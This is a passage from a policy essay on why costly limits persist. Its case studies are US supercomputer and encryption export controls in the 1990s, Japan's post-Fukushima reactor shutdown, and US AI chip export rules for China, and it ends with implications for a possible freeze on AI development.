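In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had bought several computers from Silicon Graphics, a Californian firm, for a nuclear weapons laboratory. He boasted that they were ten times faster than anything Russia had owned before. The machines ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the limit for military buyers, and the firm had no export licence. Its managers said the Russians had told them the computers were for environmental science. Under the 1996 rules, the exporter judged whether a buyer was civilian. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against the spread of nuclear weapons, called this a "dishonor system" because the exporter made money by not looking closely.

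In April an official told Congress that China had 47 American supercomputers. One Sun Microsystems machine was found at a Chinese military research institute, and China returned it that November.

Congress responded the same month, in the defence authorization act for 1998. Exporters now had to notify the government before selling any computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and any of four departments could demand a licence within ten days. American officials also had to check the computers after delivery. To raise the notification level, the president had to justify the change to Congress and wait six months. The Clinton administration opposed the new rules, and BXA testified that "we cannot control the uncontrollable".

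Congress tightened a limit in response to a visible danger while the limit's opportunity cost was rising, as the reply from growing danger predicts. The next table shows how long the effect lasted. Its last column shows the 1996 limit doubled every 18 months.

| Date | Actual limit | Limit that kept pace with chips |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| November 1997 | 7,000 | 16,300 |
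| July 1999 | 12,300 | 35,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 58,200 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 70,600 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 112,000 |

The limit lagged behind chips for several years but had overtaken them again by January 2001, a little over three years after Congress acted. The delay to the next increase was shorter. According to a Commerce Department report, *High Performance Computers*, officials wanted each set of limits to work for 18 to 24 months, so the limits of January 1996 were due for replacement by January 1998 at the latest. The administration announced new ones in July 1999, about a year and a half late. The scandal probably caused much of this delay, but officials were also waiting for an outside study of computer speeds, which was not ready until April 1998.

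A second alarm had much less effect. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate transfers of technology to China. Its public report, released on 25 May 1999, concluded that Chinese buyers had got around American computer controls and that China was obstructing inspections. It recommended lower limits on the speed of computers exported to China if inspections did not improve. Five weeks later, President Clinton raised the limits. His reason, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*, was that keeping the old limits would harm national security as well as the computer industry.

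The administration could make this argument because the American military was increasingly buying commercial technology. BXA told Congress that controls reduced the sales that paid for the next generation of chips, on which the armed forces would depend. Rising commercial value had therefore become a security reason to loosen the limit. In the repeated game, growth in G would also reduce L, so the two sides of the comparison would not be independent.

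Congress never repealed its 1997 rules, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 to keep them. But by 2001 the waiting period had shrunk from six months to 60 days. Each rise in the notification level also left fewer computers to inspect, until most of those the rules had originally covered fell outside them. About 700 inspections in China were still outstanding in January 2002.

### Encryption

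Until the end of 1996, the practical limit for most encryption exports was a 40-bit key, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes. The State Department controlled stronger products as munitions. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper must try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

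The Clinton administration then moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Firms could export products of any strength if the products allowed key recovery, a way for someone other than the user to obtain the key, for example when police have a court order. The stated aim was to promote electronic commerce and secure communications while protecting national security and public safety.

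| From | What firms could export | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Before the end of 1996 | 40-bit keys | Stronger products needed State Department approval |
| End of 1996 | Any key length with key recovery, or 56 bits without it for two years | A one-time review, and for 56 bits a commitment to develop key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56 bits worldwide, and 128 bits or more for banks, health care and online merchants in certain countries | Use of a licence exception |
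| January 2000 | Any key length to most buyers outside countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism | A technical review |

The details in the third row come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). By then the administration was already retreating from key recovery, and the rules of January 2000 dropped it. Firms seemed satisfied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, although privacy groups still worried about surveillance.

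Faster chips cannot explain this loosening of the limit on key length. If computing power doubles every 18 months, adding one bit every 18 months keeps a key equally hard to guess. At that rate, raising the limit from 40 bits to 56 would have taken 24 years. The government raised it in about two, and removed it for most buyers a little over a year later.

It was also not clear that the danger from these exports had shrunk. In 1999 the House committees on intelligence and the armed services rewrote a bill that would have freed encryption exports, so that the president could set the permitted key length. The administration opposed freeing exports by law, though it was preparing to allow most of them by regulation.

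### What the limits were said to cost

The best-known early estimate of the losses from export controls appeared in the National Academy of Sciences' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). William Finan, a consultant, calculated that the controls had reduced American firms' sales by $9.3 billion in 1985 and American employment by 188,000 jobs. He and a second consultant also studied the administrative cost of compliance and the business that firms lost to competitors. Members of the Academy's panel complained that customers abroad, including some in friendly countries, were abandoning American products because licences were slow and uncertain. The panel warned that reliable figures on the effects of controls were very hard to obtain.

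The study's sponsors had interests on both sides. They included the departments of Commerce, Defense and State, as well as General Electric and the trade associations of the electronics and semiconductor industries. The panel had executives from Hewlett-Packard and other exporters, a former defence secretary and two former directors of the National Security Agency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reports that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, suggested the drafters cared more about profits than security. Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate, which also suited the Pentagon's case, that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year.

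Lost sales overstate the cost of export controls to a country, because its engineers and factories can do other, somewhat less valuable work. Elwell starts from a 1995 study's estimate that all American controls reduced exports by $10 billion to $40 billion. He compares export controls with other trade restrictions and concludes that the economy probably lost 5% to 35% of that amount, or $0.5 billion to $14 billion. His most likely range is $2 billion to $4 billion. Even $14 billion is only 0.2% of American output. The estimate omits any lasting harm to innovation, which Elwell considers possible but very uncertain.

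The cost was much larger for the firms concerned, and it grew with the speed of progress, because a computer, unlike a barrel of oil, loses value during a delay as newer models come out. A licence could take several months, and a Sun Microsystems executive told Congress in 1994 that the company's products lasted 18 months on average. A three-month wait would use up a sixth of a product's life.

Some of the industry's claims look high. The Council on Competitiveness, which favoured freer trade, claimed after the 1993 reform that the remaining controls on fast computers cost $640 million in sales. Manufacturers told BXA that they had exported 1,437 such machines worth $785 million between January 1996 and March 1997, or about $630 million a year. If both figures were right, the controls were preventing sales worth about as much as those that went ahead. Only 91 of the machines, worth about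 $50 million at the average price, went to Tier 3 countries.

The estimates for encryption were larger and varied more. Thirteen large technology companies, including IBM and AT&T, paid for a study that predicted losses of up to $60 billion, or 30% of the computer sales expected around 2000. In April 1998, Erik Olbeter and Christopher Hamilton of the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, estimated that the encryption policy would cost $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. McCullagh (1998) reported in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* that a system for storing keys would have raised the upper figure to $140 billion.

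Olbeter and Hamilton counted the sales that encryption firms would lose and indirect losses, such as the savings other companies would miss by avoiding cheap networks they considered insecure. The indirect losses are the hardest to check, and they must have made up much of the total, since the American market for encryption products was worth little more than $1 billion. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost to consumers of mandatory key storage at $200 million to $2 billion a year, while the institute's figures imply almost $9 billion.

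Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, reports that Olbeter called the study the first systematic calculation by an organization outside the high-tech industry. Olbeter's statement doesn't show who paid for the study, since an institute outside the industry can still receive industry funding.

The institute expected the cost to grow. Its five-year total averages $7 billion to $19 billion a year, but its estimate for consumers in 1999 was only $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion, according to *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, a FreedomWorks campaign paper against the controls. Unless the 1999 figure leaves out a large part of the cost, most of the projected loss fell in later years, when more business would move online.

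### Whether foreign products and ordinary chips forced the change

If a rival can buy the same product elsewhere, an export ban gives up sales without reducing the danger. Officials call this foreign availability. It was the industry's main argument, and a good one for slower machines. By 1993, firms in Taiwan and South Korea, which were not CoCom members, were taking business from American workstation makers. In 1997, BXA thought nobody could control computers below 4,000 MTOPS, because factories in Taiwan, Korea and China were making thousands of personal computers. By 2004, an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the limit had stayed at 7,000, it would have covered machines sold in any computer shop.

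The speed of those desktops is a poor explanation for a limit of 190,000, which was at least 15 times higher. President George W. Bush justified raising the limit by naming ten companies that would sell servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors by early 2002. Congress's audit office, the GAO, contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was making one (*Export Controls*, 2002). The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one. Japan had sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a limit of 28,000, and they moved to the American level only after the United States had acted alone.

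Commerce Department officials said they had done no formal study of foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally. The review had begun with a letter from a coalition of computer exporters.

The State Department argued more convincingly that buyers could link many small computers into a cluster and get the speed of a large one. But in an October 2001 analysis, the Pentagon concluded that a cluster could not match a single fast machine, and GAO noted that home-made clusters were hard to run. India's experience fits both views. After years of delay over an American export licence for a Cray supercomputer, India built its own machine and began to sell it. Supporters of the controls replied that the refusal had slowed India's nuclear weapons work by four years, and that India would not have needed to build a computer if another country had been willing to sell it one.

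The argument was stronger for encryption, because software costs almost nothing to copy and mathematicians everywhere can write it. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, claimed that foreign products were as good as American ones or better. He was writing for the Cato Institute, which opposed the controls, but his examples included GOST, a Soviet-era cipher, and the Soviet Union did not need American software to keep its secrets. Yet strong foreign ciphers had existed for years while the 40-bit limit stayed in place, so their existence alone cannot explain why the limit ended when it did.

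### Whether the danger seemed smaller

The end of the Cold War explains the early changes well. Computer firms had lobbied for higher limits in the 1980s too, but the Pentagon delayed or weakened several reforms. Johnston writes that, with no urgent threat, supporters of trade won almost every dispute in Clinton's first years. A government-commissioned Stanford University study in 1995 expressed doubt that the remaining dangers justified controls as well as the Cold War ones had. The limit also rose most relative to chip performance during this period.

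Fear of nuclear proliferation was growing at the same time, especially after the 1991 Gulf War revealed Iraq's secret weapons programmes. But the threat from several smaller countries did not unite the allies, or US government departments, as the Soviet threat had.

This explanation does not hold after 1997. The steepest rises in the limit followed the Russian scandal and the Cox report, and the last came less than four months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2001 the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons reported that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to Chinese weapon designers. The new limit was 19 times that level. Defence officials told GAO that they had based it on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses.

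### How much rising value explains

Progress in chips made the forbidden sales more valuable and the limits harder to enforce. Nobody can say how much each effect contributed to the 6.7 doublings of the limit that kept pace with chips. The government would have had to raise the limit by about that much anyway to avoid requiring licences for ordinary office computers.

The 2.5 extra doublings before 1996 were due more to the end of the Cold War. Rising commercial value had led the industry to seek similar changes for years, but it got them only when the Soviet threat had gone, because the fall in perceived danger removed most of the resistance.

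The 0.8 doublings after 1996 remain to be explained, and nearly all of that increase came with the last rise. Foreign competitors were not yet selling such machines, and the danger had not fallen, so the best remaining explanation is the commercial value that the industry expected in the future. In 2001 firms applied for only 16 licences to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the government approved 15. GAO thought that losing these sales would hardly affect American manufacturers. But industry representatives had told officials that China was the market that mattered in the long term, and that foreign firms would capture it if the limit stayed. A limit can therefore lose support while its cost is still small, if the people who bear the cost expect it to grow and the government listens to them.

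The rising value of encryption probably explains more of the change in its export limits. Strong foreign products were available before and after the change, and the police and intelligence agencies still had reasons to object. The biggest change between 1996 and 2000 was the growth in business that depended on secure connections. The 1998 exemptions went first to banks, health care and online merchants, where weak encryption would have done the most harm.

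## Japan's idle reactors after Fukushima

The scandal over computers in a Russian weapons laboratory kept American export limits tight for about three years. The meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, a far worse event, kept most of Japan's reactors idle for more than a decade. Japan paid every year for imported fuel to replace their power, and no second accident renewed the fear. The shutdown is therefore a good test of how long one visible disaster can keep an expensive limit in place.

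### How the reactors stopped

Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, according to Kyodo News' *Japan FY2025 nuclear output highest since 2011 crisis at 34% of capacity*. They stopped at different times, because Japanese reactors shut down for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident their operators could not get agreement to restart them. Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, ran until March 2012, and the last reactor in the country stopped that May. Two reactors at the Ohi plant restarted in July 2012 and stopped again in September 2013. Japan generated no nuclear power in the fiscal year that began in April 2014.

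*The Restart of Nuclear Power Plants*, an official account from Japan's economy ministry (METI), says the reactors stopped so that operators could take safety measures. To restart one, an operator had to satisfy the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a new regulator, that the reactor met the stricter standards of July 2013. Then the governor of the prefecture and the host town had to agree. No statute gives them a veto, but operators do not restart reactors without their consent. Residents could also ask a court for an injunction. In March 2016 a district court stopped two reactors at the Takahama plant, one of which had been back in service for only a few weeks. A higher court lifted the order a year later.

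Because any one of these bodies could keep a reactor idle, none could restart one alone. If none of them acted, the limit stayed in place. American waivers for Russian oil were similar in that sanctions returned whenever a licence expired, but a single department could issue the next licence.

### What the shutdown cost

The economy ministry estimated the extra cost of fuel at about ¥2.3 trillion in fiscal 2011, ¥3.1 trillion in 2012, ¥3.6 trillion in 2013 and ¥3.4 trillion in 2014. The 2013 figure was about $36 billion, or 0.7% of Japan's economic output. Between fiscal 2010 and 2014, the average price of electricity rose by about a quarter for households and nearly 40% for industry, although some of that increase would have happened anyway because fuel for Japan's existing power stations became more expensive.

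For these figures, the ministry assumed that the reactors would have generated as much as they did on average from 2008 to 2010, and that plants burning gas, oil and coal replaced all the missing electricity. This probably overstates the fuel bill, because households and factories made up for some of the shortfall by using less. The ministry also used current fuel prices, so its estimate went up when the price of oil rose or the yen fell, even if the number of idle reactors barely changed. But the estimate leaves out the harm from burning more coal and gas, and what operators spent on idle plants. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owns Fukushima Daiichi, has spent nearly ¥1.2 trillion since 2011 on safety at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, according to CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant*.

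The cost then fell as Japan's price for liquefied natural gas dropped from about $16 per million British thermal units in 2013 to about $7 in 2016, but the price rose to about $18 in 2022. In fiscal 2025 Japan's 33 operable reactors, with a capacity of 33.1 gigawatts, produced 33.6% of the electricity they could have. At 70% they would have generated another 106 billion kilowatt-hours. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units for each thousand kilowatt-hours, so the gas to replace that electricity would cost roughly $5 billion a year at the 2016 price and $13 billion at the 2022 price.

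The value Japan gave up by keeping its reactors idle rose and fell with the price of fuel, much as it does under an oil embargo. A reactor was no more useful in 2025 than in 2013, which makes it easier to see how the public's reason for bearing the cost changed over time.

### When support overtook opposition

For thirty years before the accident, 20% to 30% of Japanese people wanted to abolish or reduce nuclear power. In *継続調査でみる原子力発電に対する世論*, Kitada (2013) compared surveys from seven organisations and found that the share had risen to 70% four to six months after the accident.

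The Asahi Shimbun, a national newspaper, has asked about restarting the idle reactors since 2013.

| Asahi poll | For restarts | Against |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | 28% | 58% |
| October 2016 | 29% | 57% |
| 2022 | 38% | 47% |
| February 2023 | 51% | 42% |
| February 2024 | 50% | 35% |
| February 2026 | 51% | 35% |

The 2013 figures come from Yamaguchi's *Fukushima Now (30)*, an article for an anti-nuclear group, and the 2016 figures are from DW. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* gives the next two results and reports that support stayed near 30% in every poll before 2022. The Asahi Shimbun published the 2024 result, and Sputnik's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026) has the latest.

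Support overtook opposition between the 2022 and 2023 polls, almost twelve years after the accident. Between those polls, Russia invaded Ukraine and fuel prices soared. In the 2023 poll, 81% of respondents felt energy costs had become a heavier burden on their daily lives.

Polls by other newspapers found a similar change in the same period. Mainichi Shimbun polls found 32% for restarts and 48% against in February 2018, but 47% for and 30% against in May 2022 (The Japan Times, 2022). Support in polls by the Nikkei, a business newspaper, rose from 44% in September 2021 to 53% in March 2022 (The Japan Times, 2022). The Nikkei asked about restarting reactors if their safety could be ensured, which probably made it easier to say yes.

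Expensive energy alone probably does not explain why Japanese public opinion turned in favor of restarts. In 2013 Japan paid nearly as much for gas, in dollars, as it would in 2022, and almost every reactor was idle, yet opponents of restarts outnumbered supporters by two to one. The price of gas then fell by more than half, and by October 2016 support had risen by one point. Public opinion seems to have responded little to the price during those years. The 2022 shock was larger for consumers because the yen had weakened, which made the price in yen about 50% higher than in 2013. But that difference alone is unlikely to have moved support from 30 points behind opposition to nine points ahead.

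### Fading fear and rising prices

A yearly survey by JAERO helps to separate the two effects. The foundation works with power companies to inform the public about nuclear energy, so it has an interest in the answers, but it has used the same method since 2006. Interviewers leave a questionnaire at 1,200 homes and collect it later. Most of the questionnaire covers unrelated subjects, so people do not refuse because of the nuclear questions. The figures in the table come from JAERO's *2024年度 原子力に関する世論調査 調査結果のお知らせ* (2025).

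| Year | Abolish nuclear power at once | Phase it out gradually | Keep or increase it | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 16.2% | 47.8% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| 2016 | 16.9% | 45.2% | 10.1% | 23.7% |
| 2018 | 12.1% | 48.4% | 9.6% | 23.7% |
| 2021 | 7.5% | 52.8% | 11.3% | 23.8% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 44.0% | 17.4% | 28.8% |
| 2024 | 4.9% | 39.8% | 18.3% | 33.1% |

The share of respondents who wanted to abolish nuclear power immediately was no lower in 2016 than in 2014, but it fell by more than half over the next five years, before the invasion of Ukraine. Gradual phase-out was the only answer that gained much over those five years. Support for keeping or increasing nuclear power barely grew in that period, then rose suddenly in 2022. Nagata (2026), in *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy*, attributes the rise to worries about energy supply after the invasion.

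JAERO asked different people each year, so the survey can't show how individual opinions changed. But the pattern suggests that the firmest opposition first weakened over time, and that the price shock then created supporters. A shock of the same size in 2016 might have had much less effect.

Forgetting explains only part of the change in opinion over time, because some of the most supportive people had little to forget. In the Asahi poll of February 2024, restarts were favoured by 73% of those aged 18 to 29, who were between 5 and 16 at the time of the accident. Half of those aged 70 and over were opposed.

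People also had new evidence about reactor safety. Operators had built sea walls and installed backup power, and several reactors had run for years under the new rules without a serious accident. JAERO's *直近5年間で原子力利用の「即時廃止」、再稼働の否定的な意見が減少傾向* (2022) found that between 2017 and 2021 favourable views of restarts came to outnumber unfavourable ones on electricity supply, cost and compliance with the new safety standards. People who feared reactors less in 2021 than in 2011 may have been responding reasonably to a smaller danger.

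Reminders of the accident did little to reverse the trend. On 1 January 2024 an earthquake on the Noto Peninsula damaged equipment at the Shika nuclear plant. In an Asahi poll seven weeks later, support was almost unchanged from the year before and opposition had dropped by seven points. In January 2026 Chubu Electric Power admitted that it might have underestimated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant, and in the following month's poll support was again 51%. Neither plant released radiation or caused an evacuation, and a warning may even reassure people if nothing worse follows.

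### Vetoes that outlasted the opposition

National opinion did not decide when Japan restarted its reactors. The first reactor to meet the new standards, at Sendai in the far south-west, restarted in August 2015, when opponents of restarts led supporters by almost 30 points. Ten of the 15 reactors that have restarted so far did so before the Asahi found, in 2023, that more people favoured restarts than opposed them. Only five followed in the next three years.

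The ten early reactors were all in western Japan, where host communities agreed relatively soon. Restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was much harder. The plant belongs to the company responsible for the Fukushima accident and sends its electricity hundreds of kilometres to the Tokyo region. The people of Niigata prefecture, where it stands, would suffer most from an accident there but get little of the benefit. In 2016 they elected a governor who had promised to refuse a restart, by 528,455 votes to his main rival's 465,044.

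The regulator approved the plant's new design in December 2017 but then, after security lapses, barred TEPCO from running it for more than two years. Niigata's governor did not consent until November 2025. By then, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025), the national government had promised to pay for all the evacuation routes and to extend financial support from communities within 10 kilometres of a nuclear plant to those within 30. TEPCO had pledged ¥100 billion for new businesses and jobs. In the repeated game's terms, Niigata had almost no G of its own until someone else paid it. High gas prices gave the national government a reason to want the restart, but it didn't hold the veto.

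Unit 6 restarted in January 2026, almost 14 years after it stopped. TEPCO halted it twice because of equipment alarms before commercial operation began on 16 April.

Some of the delay came from regulatory review rather than local politics. The operator of the Tomari plant applied in July 2013 to restart three reactors, and the first received its initial approval in July 2025, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. The regulator rejected a reactor at Tsuruga because of an active fault underneath it. Technical judgements like this one about particular sites kept reactors idle regardless of public opinion on nuclear power.

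Local leaders may also have misjudged public feeling. In JAERO's 2024 survey, respondents were fairly evenly divided on whether to proceed with restarts, but more of them thought the public as a whole had not accepted restarts than thought it had. A governor who shared that impression would overestimate the anger a restart would cause.

### The energy crisis of 2026

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz gave Japan another reason to use its reactors, though its politics had already moved in that direction. In October 2025 the governing parties agreed to promote restarts. The main opposition party, which had once promised to end nuclear power, accepted restarts before the election of February 2026. That party lost badly, and the two parties that still called for abolition won five seats between them, as Jiji Press' *「１強」首相、再稼働まい進＝野党惨敗、消えた脱原発* reported in March. Jiji expected the jump in the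 oil price to help the government's plans.

By the autumn, no reactor had restarted in response to the crisis. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 had restarted a month before the war began. In May, Kyodo News reported that no other restart was due before April 2027, because no idle reactor had both passed the safety review and won local consent. Tomari 3's owner had hoped to restart it early in 2027, but it would probably be late because its sea wall was taking longer to build than planned.

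An inquiry confirmed that Chubu Electric had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The company's president and chairman resigned, and in September it withdrew its applications to restart two reactors there. The total remained at 15, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). When the oil price rose, the American president could suspend oil sanctions within days, but no Japanese official could clear a reactor to restart that quickly.

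The Asahi's latest poll appeared twelve days before the war, so it cannot show whether the crisis changed opinion. Even a larger majority would not achieve much by itself, because the remaining obstacles are mostly practical. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that the spent fuel pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will be full in five years, and that Japan has no permanent place to put the waste.

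### How far the comparison with AI holds

Japan's experience gives some support to the reply from growing danger. A single accident sustained majority opposition for about a decade, including the years when the shutdown cost most. Power companies had a strong interest in ending the limit and close ties to the government, yet by March 2026 they had restarted fewer than a third of the reactors they had in 2011. An industry with a lot of money at stake cannot always get rid of a limit within a few years.

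A limit on AI prompted by an accident would have to stay in place while its cost kept growing. The ministry's estimate of Japan's fuel bill rose by a little over half between 2011 and 2013 and then levelled off. In the earlier example of an AI freeze with slow adoption of existing models, the yearly loss rises ninefold between the first year and the third. If public fear of AI lasted as long as fear of reactors did, the cost would multiply many times before the fear began to fade.

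However, the reply depends on a danger that keeps growing, whereas Japan's accident was in the past and the danger probably shrank as operators improved their plants. New accidents might have kept opposition high, but Japan had none, so its polls can't be used to measure that effect. They do suggest that minor incidents won't be enough to sustain opposition. A freeze on AI would also lack the reassuring evidence that Japan gained from restarting reactors, because years without an accident would show that the permitted models were safe but reveal very little about the forbidden ones.

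Japan also idled its reactors on its own, so it had no partners whose compliance it needed to monitor. Its neighbours kept running theirs, and the shutdown made Japan poorer, but it gave no rival a lasting military advantage. The pressure to restart the reactors came almost entirely from domestic costs, so the case shows little about how states would behave if they feared that another country was about to break a joint freeze.

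The vetoes might be easier to copy. They kept reactors idle long after national opinion had changed, chiefly because the people who held them gained little from a restart. Nobody holds a comparable veto over AI by default. A laboratory does not need consent from the people who would suffer if its model caused a disaster, and no prefecture represents them. A government could create a body whose approval was required to end a freeze, but its members would need to be people who did not expect to profit much from the next model. The drawback is that Japan's vetoes also applied to reactors that had become much safer, and overcoming them took years of engineering and large payments.

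A long shutdown makes reactors harder to restart. According to The Star's *Embracing a nuclear-powered future* (2026), half of the people working at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 had never worked at an operating plant, and Japanese universities admitted 177 students to nuclear courses in 2024, down from 317 just before the accident. A freeze on AI would have nearly the opposite effect, because engineers would keep working with the permitted models while the laboratories' spare computing power grew.

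## American limits on AI chip sales to China

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, making this the longest-running limit aimed at frontier AI. The restricted chips have become far more valuable in that time. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, took in about $6 billion in the quarter when the rules began and $115.8 billion in a single quarter four years later. The limit still has support in Washington, which suggests that a rising opportunity cost does not weaken every kind of limit. The government loosened it in 2025 and early 2026, but closed the main legal way around it in November 2026. By early December, Congress was close to passing further restrictions.

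### How the thresholds worked

Under the rules of October 2022, exporters needed a licence to sell China any chip that had a computing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials would normally refuse the licence. The score multiplies the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Officials said they wanted to keep such chips out of Chinese weapons programmes, military planning and surveillance.

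Connection speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia reduced the speed to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the computing power the same, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 had the same computing power as the H100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, which scored about 15,800.

In October 2023 officials dropped the connection test. They kept the score of 4,800, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a measure of density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92, to stop firms from getting around the rule by linking many small, powerful chips. A lower band of control began at a TPP of 2,400 for large chips of moderate density.

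Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It had less than a sixth of the H100's computing power but faster memory. The lower computing power made it poor for training new models, but it was quite good for running existing ones for customers, which depends heavily on memory speed.

The 2023 rule also covered chip sales to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, but it did not clearly cover renting access to chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of AI chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes. Data centres there rented computing time to Chinese firms that could not lawfully buy the chips.

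### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion, and it wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments that it had no other use for. It expected to lose another $8 billion of sales the next quarter.

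The write-down is the best known of these figures, but it is the least useful for judging whether the limit could last, because it was a one-time charge caused by a sudden change. The lost sales would have continued for as long as the ban did, but they overstate Nvidia's loss because the company also saved the cost of making the chips.

The ban lasted three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump said that Nvidia would hand over 15% of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales, which would have been $1.2 billion a quarter on sales of $8 billion. Neither the magnets nor the payment made the H20 any less useful in a supercomputer, so officials had either stopped believing in the danger they cited in April or decided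 to accept it in return for concessions.

They collected very little, because Beijing did not want the chips. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, less than 0.1% of its revenue.

### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. The decision let Chinese buyers get as much computing power per chip as they could in the summer of 2023, when the H800 was still legal, and the H200 has more memory and faster connections than the H800.

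The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. Officials would consider each application for chips with a TPP below 21,000 instead of presuming they would refuse it. This ceiling is 4.4 times the threshold of October 2022. If the threshold had doubled every 18 months, the old rule of thumb for chips, it would have reached 4.5 times its original level. Much of the loosening therefore kept pace with technology, as it had with computers in the 1990s.

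Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on the sales. Exports could not reduce the supply for American customers, and shipments to China could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which also incurred a 25% tariff there. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had similarly argued during months of lobbying that keeping American chips out of China helped Chinese chip makers.

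The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records cited in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Few of them arrived, and in July an American official described H200 shipments as "minimal". In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips, or a ninth of the number approved.

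The Chinese government was again the main obstacle to sales. About 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in November because Chinese officials had withheld permission to import them in bulk, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips, but gave no reason. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming none from data-centre computing chips in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

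### Lost sales beside Nvidia's revenue

The next table shows each estimate alongside Nvidia's revenue for the relevant quarter. Some rows give sales that Nvidia expected to lose, while others give sales that a looser rule allowed.

| Step | Chinese sales at stake in a quarter | Nvidia's total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First licence requirement, August to October 2022 | $0.4 billion at risk | $5.9 billion | 7% |
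| H20 ban, May to July 2025 | $8 billion lost | $46.7 billion | 17% |
| H20 allowed again, August to October 2025 | $2–5 billion hoped for, $0.05 billion sold | $57.0 billion | 4–9% hoped for, 0.1% sold |
| H200 allowed, August to October 2026 | $2.4 billion sold | $115.8 billion | 2% |
| Rule on rented chips, November 2026 | $11–15.5 billion at risk | $130 billion (forecast) | 8–12% |

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of revenue in the next year. The last row shows that amount spread over four quarters. In dollars, the amount at risk has grown about thirtyfold or more since 2022. As a share of revenue, the amount at risk rose until 2025 and then fell.

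According to Nvidia's annual accounts, its revenue from China, measured by billing location, grew from $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022 to $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 26% to 13% over the same period because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

Huang's own estimates follow the same pattern. In August 2025 he valued the Chinese market at $50 billion that year, if Nvidia could offer competitive products there, and expected it to grow by about 50% a year, which implies about $75 billion in 2026. Nvidia's annualized revenue rose from $228 billion in autumn 2025 to $463 billion in autumn 2026, so the missing market would have shrunk from 22% of that revenue to 16%. Huang was lobbying for access when he gave these estimates, which describe what Chinese customers might spend if neither government restricted the trade.

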